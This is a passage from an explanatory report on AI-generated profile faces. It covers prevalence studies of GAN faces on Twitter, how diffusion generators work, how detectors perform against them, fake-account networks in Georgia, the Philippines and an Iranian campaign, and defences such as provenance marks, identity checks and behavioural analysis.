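Both of the main prevalence studies used Twitter's free feed of 1% of public tweets shortly before the company closed it. Yang and colleagues collected their 254,275 profiles on 1 June 2023. From the 54 and 113 pictures that passed the manual check, they estimated that 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts used GAN faces. Applied to about 40 million daily active users, that range gives 8,537 to 17,864 accounts. They call this a lower bound because their method misses edited faces and they counted a picture only when both annotators agreed.

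Ricker and colleagues had sampled nearly 60 times as many profile pictures, 14,989,385, from 7 to 15 March 2023. They classified 7,723 of them, or 0.052%, as generated.

A first filter removed the 57% of pictures that had no reasonably large face. A neural network then scored the rest. The researchers had trained it on faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com that they had uploaded to Twitter as profile pictures and downloaded again, so that the training images had gone through Twitter's compression. Existing detectors did much worse on images processed this way.

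To set the threshold and estimate errors, they labelled the 1,000 highest-scoring pictures from a tenth of the sample by hand. Among other aids, they used GAN inversion, which searches for the numbers that would make StyleGAN2 reproduce a given picture. The copy of a generated face is almost identical to the original, while the copy of a real face usually has visible differences.

They estimate that the detector missed about 3% of the generated faces, and that 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real (the false discovery rate). That implies only about 108 mistaken flags among almost 15 million pictures, far fewer than a 1% false positive rate would produce. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, since the team left out 90 pictures it couldn't confidently label. However, the detector also missed only 2.75% of the 1,420 GAN pictures that Yang and colleagues had collected independently.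 The detector is designed specifically for faces like those from thispersondoesnotexist.com, so neither error rate applies to other kinds of synthetic portrait.

The two results are close, considering how much the methods differ. Ricker and colleagues attribute their higher figure to better detection and to leaving out accounts with Twitter's default picture. The timing may matter just as much, since 1,996 of the generated faces in their sample belonged to accounts with exactly 106 followers, which the researchers trace to one large network. Without those accounts, the share would have been about 0.038%, within the smaller study's range. A single operator can therefore shift the count noticeably, so neither figure necessarily holds at other times.

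Many of the accounts were new and came in batches. In all, 52% dated from 2023, compared with 6% of accounts with real pictures. Almost all the accounts in the large network appeared between 16 and 20 February. They often shared portraits, which made them easier to detect with reverse image search. The most reused faces in the whole collection each appeared on 18 profiles.

Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of the accounts with generated faces, compared with 5% of a comparison group. This suggests that many were breaking the rules, though a generated face doesn't by itself make an account fake.

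The team also looked at 1,000 of the accounts that were still active in early 2024. Politics was the main topic for 36.1% and finance, mostly cryptocurrency, for 33.1%. Another 5.1% promoted other businesses or websites, 4.3% shared sexual content, and the other 21.4% had mixed or empty timelines. These percentages don't describe GAN-face accounts as a whole, because the sample left out accounts that had already disappeared. Many of those were spam, including a Turkish group that advertised escort services. Accounts that post about politics also don't necessarily belong to influence operations.

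Repeating either study has become difficult. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and Yang and colleagues had to gather some of their later material by hand. They hoped the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, would help, but doubted it would provide what they needed. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that 12.33% of the images in a collection of election posts on X were AI-generated. That figure covers pictures people posted rather than their profile photos, so it can't be compared with 0.05%.

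## What changed when fake profiles moved beyond GAN faces?

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a free program that turns a written description into a picture. Operators of fake profiles could now describe the person they wanted instead of refreshing a website until a suitable face appeared. The new portraits lacked the fixed eye position of StyleGAN faces, and a detector built around that feature missed nearly all of them.

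### From noise to a portrait

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out the standard recipe in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. The training program takes a photograph *x*<sub>0</sub> and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As the step number *t* rises from 1 to about 1,000, *ᾱ*<sub>t</sub> falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the first steps barely change the photograph and the last ones leave only noise. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the noise the program added. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the photograph's caption, *c*, and so learns how words relate to the contents of a picture.

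To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, often a few dozen times. The overall layout settles first and details such as eyelashes come last. To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the program estimates the noise twice at each step, with the prompt and without it (∅), and exaggerates the difference:

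$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)]$$

At *s* = 1 this is simply the estimate with the prompt. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5.

Stable Diffusion doesn't put the eyes in a fixed place. Unlike StyleGAN, it was trained on captioned web pictures, in which people stand at any distance and look in any direction. A headshot prompt will usually put the face near the middle, but the eyes won't line up from one picture to the next as they do in StyleGAN's pictures.

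Some newer generators don't rely on diffusion alone. The one OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 is autoregressive, meaning it predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. A suspicious profile photo from 2026 may therefore come from any of several kinds of system, and people can rarely tell which from the picture alone.

### What a prompt gives the operator

For *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild*, Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues (2023) built a varied set of test faces using the prompt "a photo of a" followed by an age group, an ethnicity and a sex. They generated 300 pictures for each of 30 combinations, which gave them 9,000 faces from a single generator. Their method shows how little work it takes to make a face to order. An operator can add details such as a nurse's uniform or a street in Manila to the same prompt.

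Newer image generators can also create more pictures of the same fake person, which thispersondoesnotexist.com could not do. In *DreamBooth* (2022), Ruiz and colleagues showed how to adjust a diffusion model with three to five photos of one subject so that it could place that subject in new scenes. Current image tools often need only one reference portrait and an instruction, so a fake profile can now include holiday pictures of its persona.

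### Detectors had to start again

In 2023, Mundra and colleagues measured how detection varied by image source, using a second version of their detector. Like the first, it rebuilt each photo from 128 numbers and measured the error, but it used a small neural network called an autoencoder instead of principal component analysis. They trained it on 5,000 StyleGAN3 faces. With the threshold set to flag 1% of real photos, it caught 86.0% of StyleGAN3 faces and 68.2% of faces from Generated Photos.

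The detector caught only 0.9% of the Stable Diffusion faces, or about 14 out of 1,500. It also flagged 1% of real photographs, so it was no better than chance at identifying diffusion faces. The team attributes this to the faces' lack of alignment.

Aniano Porcile and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the autoencoder, trained the successor on both kinds of face. They gave a neural network 30,000 real LinkedIn photos and 30,000 synthetic faces from six generators, and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of real photos. It then caught 98.0% of new faces from those six generators and 84.5% of faces from generators it had never seen. That second average conceals an enormous spread:

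| Generator | Type | In the training set? | Faces caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | Yes | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | Yes | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Diffusion | Yes | 93.3% |
| EG3D | GAN | No | 99.5% |
| Generated Photos | GAN | No | 95.4% |
| Midjourney | Diffusion | No | 19.4% |

The detector worked well on faces from GANs it had not been trained on, but by 2023 those were less of a concern. It missed four out of five Midjourney faces. The researchers expect that adding such faces to the training set would largely solve this. That is plausible, but the same problem recurs with each new generator.

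The detector seems to rely on the structure of a face instead of faint pixel traces that compression would destroy. It still caught 88.0% of synthetic faces after heavy JPEG compression. Mirroring the pictures made no difference, but turning them upside down cut the catch rate from 98.0% to 77.7%. The detector also flagged none of the synthetic pictures without faces, even those from generators in its training set. This last result is weaker evidence because every synthetic training picture had a face and some of the real ones didn't, so the network may simply have learned that a picture without a face is real.

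Aniano Porcile and colleagues published these figures only after LinkedIn had replaced the model, so they don't describe LinkedIn's present defences. More recent tests suggest that the general problem persists. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well detectors rank fakes above real pictures, open-source image detectors scored 45% lower than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. The test covered many kinds of manipulated pictures, so it doesn't show what share of fake profile photos the detectors would catch, and it predates the generators of 2026.

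In one large experiment, ordinary people were somewhat better at spotting AI-generated images than they had been with StyleGAN faces. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca et al., 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time and did best on portraits. But they knew to expect fakes, unlike someone glancing at a connection request.

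### Invented supporters in Georgia

The most extensive recent cases come from Georgia, where researchers documented several sets of fake Facebook accounts in 2026. The accounts all supported the ruling party, Georgian Dream, or its government, mainly by liking posts.

In July the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy (ISFED), an election-monitoring group, identified 1,551 fake accounts that had boosted a television channel's post placing the party's founder, Bidzina Ivanishvili, alongside leaders of the independence movement. ISFED's *More Than 1500 Fake Facebook Accounts Supporting Bidzina Ivanishvili* (2026) reports that some profiles had AI-generated faces. Others still used stolen pictures, even though free image generators were available. These included photos of a Turkish reporter and a Turkish actress, and a still from a Hollywood romance. Several accounts shared the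 same photo.

An August investigation by Myth Detector, a Georgian fact-checking outlet, found 230 accounts promoting the prime minister's statements about "Russophobia". According to JAMnews' *Myth Detector* (2026), the commercial detector Hive Moderation rated all their profile photos more than 90% likely to be AI-generated. The researchers also saw misshapen hands and repeated compositions, such as a person with a glass of wine and Tbilisi in the background. Some accounts used slightly altered versions of the same picture.

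JAMnews gives no error rate for Hive, and a score of 90% doesn't mean that the tool is wrong one time in ten on Georgian profile photos. Still, all 230 scores were high, and this and the repeated scenes are strong evidence that the set as a whole is AI-generated. JAMnews doesn't name a generator, but StyleGAN is unlikely because its portraits usually stop at the neck and its users can't request a specific setting such as Tbilisi.

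The operators used this control to invent young and old supporters, churchgoers, athletes and happy families. They listed real banks and government agencies as the profiles' employers.

In October ISFED reported another network of more than 400 accounts, most created on 25 and 26 August. Based on visible flaws, it judged 295 of the profile photos to be AI-generated. The accounts' behaviour is better evidence of coordination than their photos. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Facebook*, explains that ISFED found ten blocks of accounts that each appeared in the same order in the lists of likes under at least five posts. Two posts on an obscure page called "Tbilisi news" each drew about 350 likes, mostly from the same network, and no comments. One of these posts still contained the unfilled placeholder "[YourArticleLink]".

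On 28 October, Myth Detector then reported 445 accounts that coordinated their likes on officials' posts. JAMnews' *Six-fingered ‘trolls’ working for Georgia’s authorities* (2026) takes its title from a well-known flaw in AI-generated hands. Extra fingers suggest that a picture is synthetic but don't show which program made it.

Adding these counts together could count some accounts twice, because they may appear in more than one investigation. ISFED's October report doesn't identify the operators or show that the party hired them.

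### Other operations, other kinds of face

Faces played a much smaller part in two investigations in the Philippines. After the Chinese embassy in Manila attacked the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism on Facebook, analysts examined more than 640 accounts that had engaged with its posts. They rated 219 as having a medium to high likelihood of being fake, because of mismatched names, posts a minute apart and long silences between bursts of activity. The centre's own report, PCIJ (2026), lists AI-generated portraits among the accounts' pictures, along with memes, stolen stock images and blank defaults. It doesn't explain how anyone identified the portraits or what generated them.

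In the second case, the Chinese network Spamouflage spammed the pages of Filipino activists with attacks on President Marcos. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook pages* (2026) describes AI-generated images in the network's posts and comments, but does not report synthetic profile faces. Two of the 50 profiles had uploaded the logo of a Telegram shop that sells Facebook accounts, and the shop was probably one of the network's suppliers. A bought account may already have a profile picture and a history, so the operator doesn't have to create them.

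In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian campaign that used seven invented journalists. The operators used these personas to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They also used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. The campaign's batches of social media comments drew little response, so its success depended on persuading editors.

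The source of the journalists' faces is less certain. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) includes an illustration labelled as AI-made photos of invented journalists, but it's unclear from the label whether the operators or the magazine produced them. One of the names, Michael Harrison, had already appeared in March, when Meta removed an Iranian campaign.

Many X accounts in another Iran-linked operation used photos of young women holding a phone or another object in front of their face, and some of the pictures seem to have come from Pinterest, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025). Analysts can't measure the eyes in such photos and have few facial flaws to look for, though a reverse image search may still find the original. The operation attracted little attention, with typical posts getting 150 to 350 views and no likes.

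Investigators can be certain which generator made a profile picture only when the generator's owner can see who used it. OpenAI could say that a ChatGPT user had made the picture for *American Observer*, a Telegram channel posing as a US news outlet, because it had records of how its own product was used, which outside researchers don't have.

A network discovered in November 2026 instead used the faces of real people. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted about the trade war between the United States and Canada. In one case, the operators took 21 seconds of a video of Ashley Hetherington, an American influencer, talking about dating. They replaced her voice, redrew her lips to match a script about Canadian politics, and looped the clip forwards and backwards for 200 seconds.

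Because the footage was real, the researchers could find the original and compare it with the fake video. Her hair and eyes matched closely, with pixel correlations of 0.90 and 0.84 (1 would be identical), but the correlation for her mouth was only 0.61. Another account made six videos with six different scripts from a single clip of the influencer Andrei Jikh. Real footage gave the operators a person who already moved and gestured naturally on camera, but they lost the main advantage of a synthetic face, which is that no original exists.

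The network's 3,201 videos drew 22.1 million plays in three months. That is a far larger audience than most of the operations above had, but Steel doesn't isolate the effect of the faces. Short videos, unlike profile pictures, also spread through recommendation systems.

Most operations have gained less from AI than this one. In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), Graphika concluded that AI had raised the output of influence operations more than their quality. The Georgian accounts fit that description. They showed hundreds of varied supporters, but the images included people with too many fingers. OpenAI similarly said its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

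### Recruiters and remote workers

Spies still approach people on LinkedIn, as the Katie Jones profile did, but official warnings don't always involve synthetic photos. In November 2025 Britain's security service, MI5, alerted members of Parliament to two LinkedIn profiles of supposed headhunters, which it said were contacting people on behalf of Chinese intelligence. The warning was about who was behind the profiles and didn't depend on their photos being fake, since a real recruiter with a real photo can make the same approach.

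There is better evidence of altered faces among North Korean remote workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the state and sometimes to steal data. In January 2025 the FBI warned that such workers had used AI and face-swapping software during video interviews. This goes well beyond a fake profile photo because the false face has to move as the worker answers questions.

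In 2024, the American security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a software engineer who used a stolen identity and a stock photo altered with AI. It had interviewed him four times by video. The background check found nothing wrong because the stolen identity belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 caught him when his new work computer began loading malware.

### Which defences still help?

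Provenance marks are meant to show where a picture came from. Content Credentials, an industry standard, attach a signed record of how someone made or edited the file. Taking a screenshot removes that record, and many websites strip it from uploaded pictures. A watermark such as Google's SynthID is in the pixels and is harder to remove, but it appears only in pictures from generators whose makers have added it. An operator can choose a free model that leaves no mark. A missing mark is also weak evidence that a profile photo is fake, since most real ones have none.

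Platform labeling performed poorly in the one recent case for which a figure is available. Steel reports that TikTok labeled only 4% of the videos built on real influencers' footage as AI-generated, and that the network didn't voluntarily disclose the use of AI in any of its videos. These videos were partly real, so the result can't be applied to synthetic portraits.

Removing fake accounts works up to a point. By 22 July 2026, 1,343 of the 1,551 accounts in ISFED's first Georgian investigation had disappeared, though Wannenmacher points out that outsiders don't know whether Facebook or the operators removed them. A month later, someone created most of the accounts in the next network in two days. Operators can replace lost accounts quickly if new faces are free.

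Identity checks, such as asking for a passport, should stop a persona who exists only as a portrait and a biography. They are less effective against someone like KnowBe4's engineer, who used a real person's identity, or against people who buy accounts that genuine users created. Compulsory checks would also expose people with good reasons to hide their names, such as activists in the countries where these operations take place. Checks make most sense where the stakes are high and the number of people is small, as in hiring.

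Behaviour remains the most useful evidence against networks, because changing the image generator doesn't alter it. Liking posts in the same order exposed the Georgian accounts, and following the same handful of new pages exposed one of the Philippine networks DFRLab investigated. Outsiders can now see less of this behaviour. Many of the Philippine profiles were locked, and Meta had recently hidden who shares a post. A lone recruiter on LinkedIn leaves even less to compare, so the recipient has to check the approach, for instance by calling the supposed employer on a number found independently.
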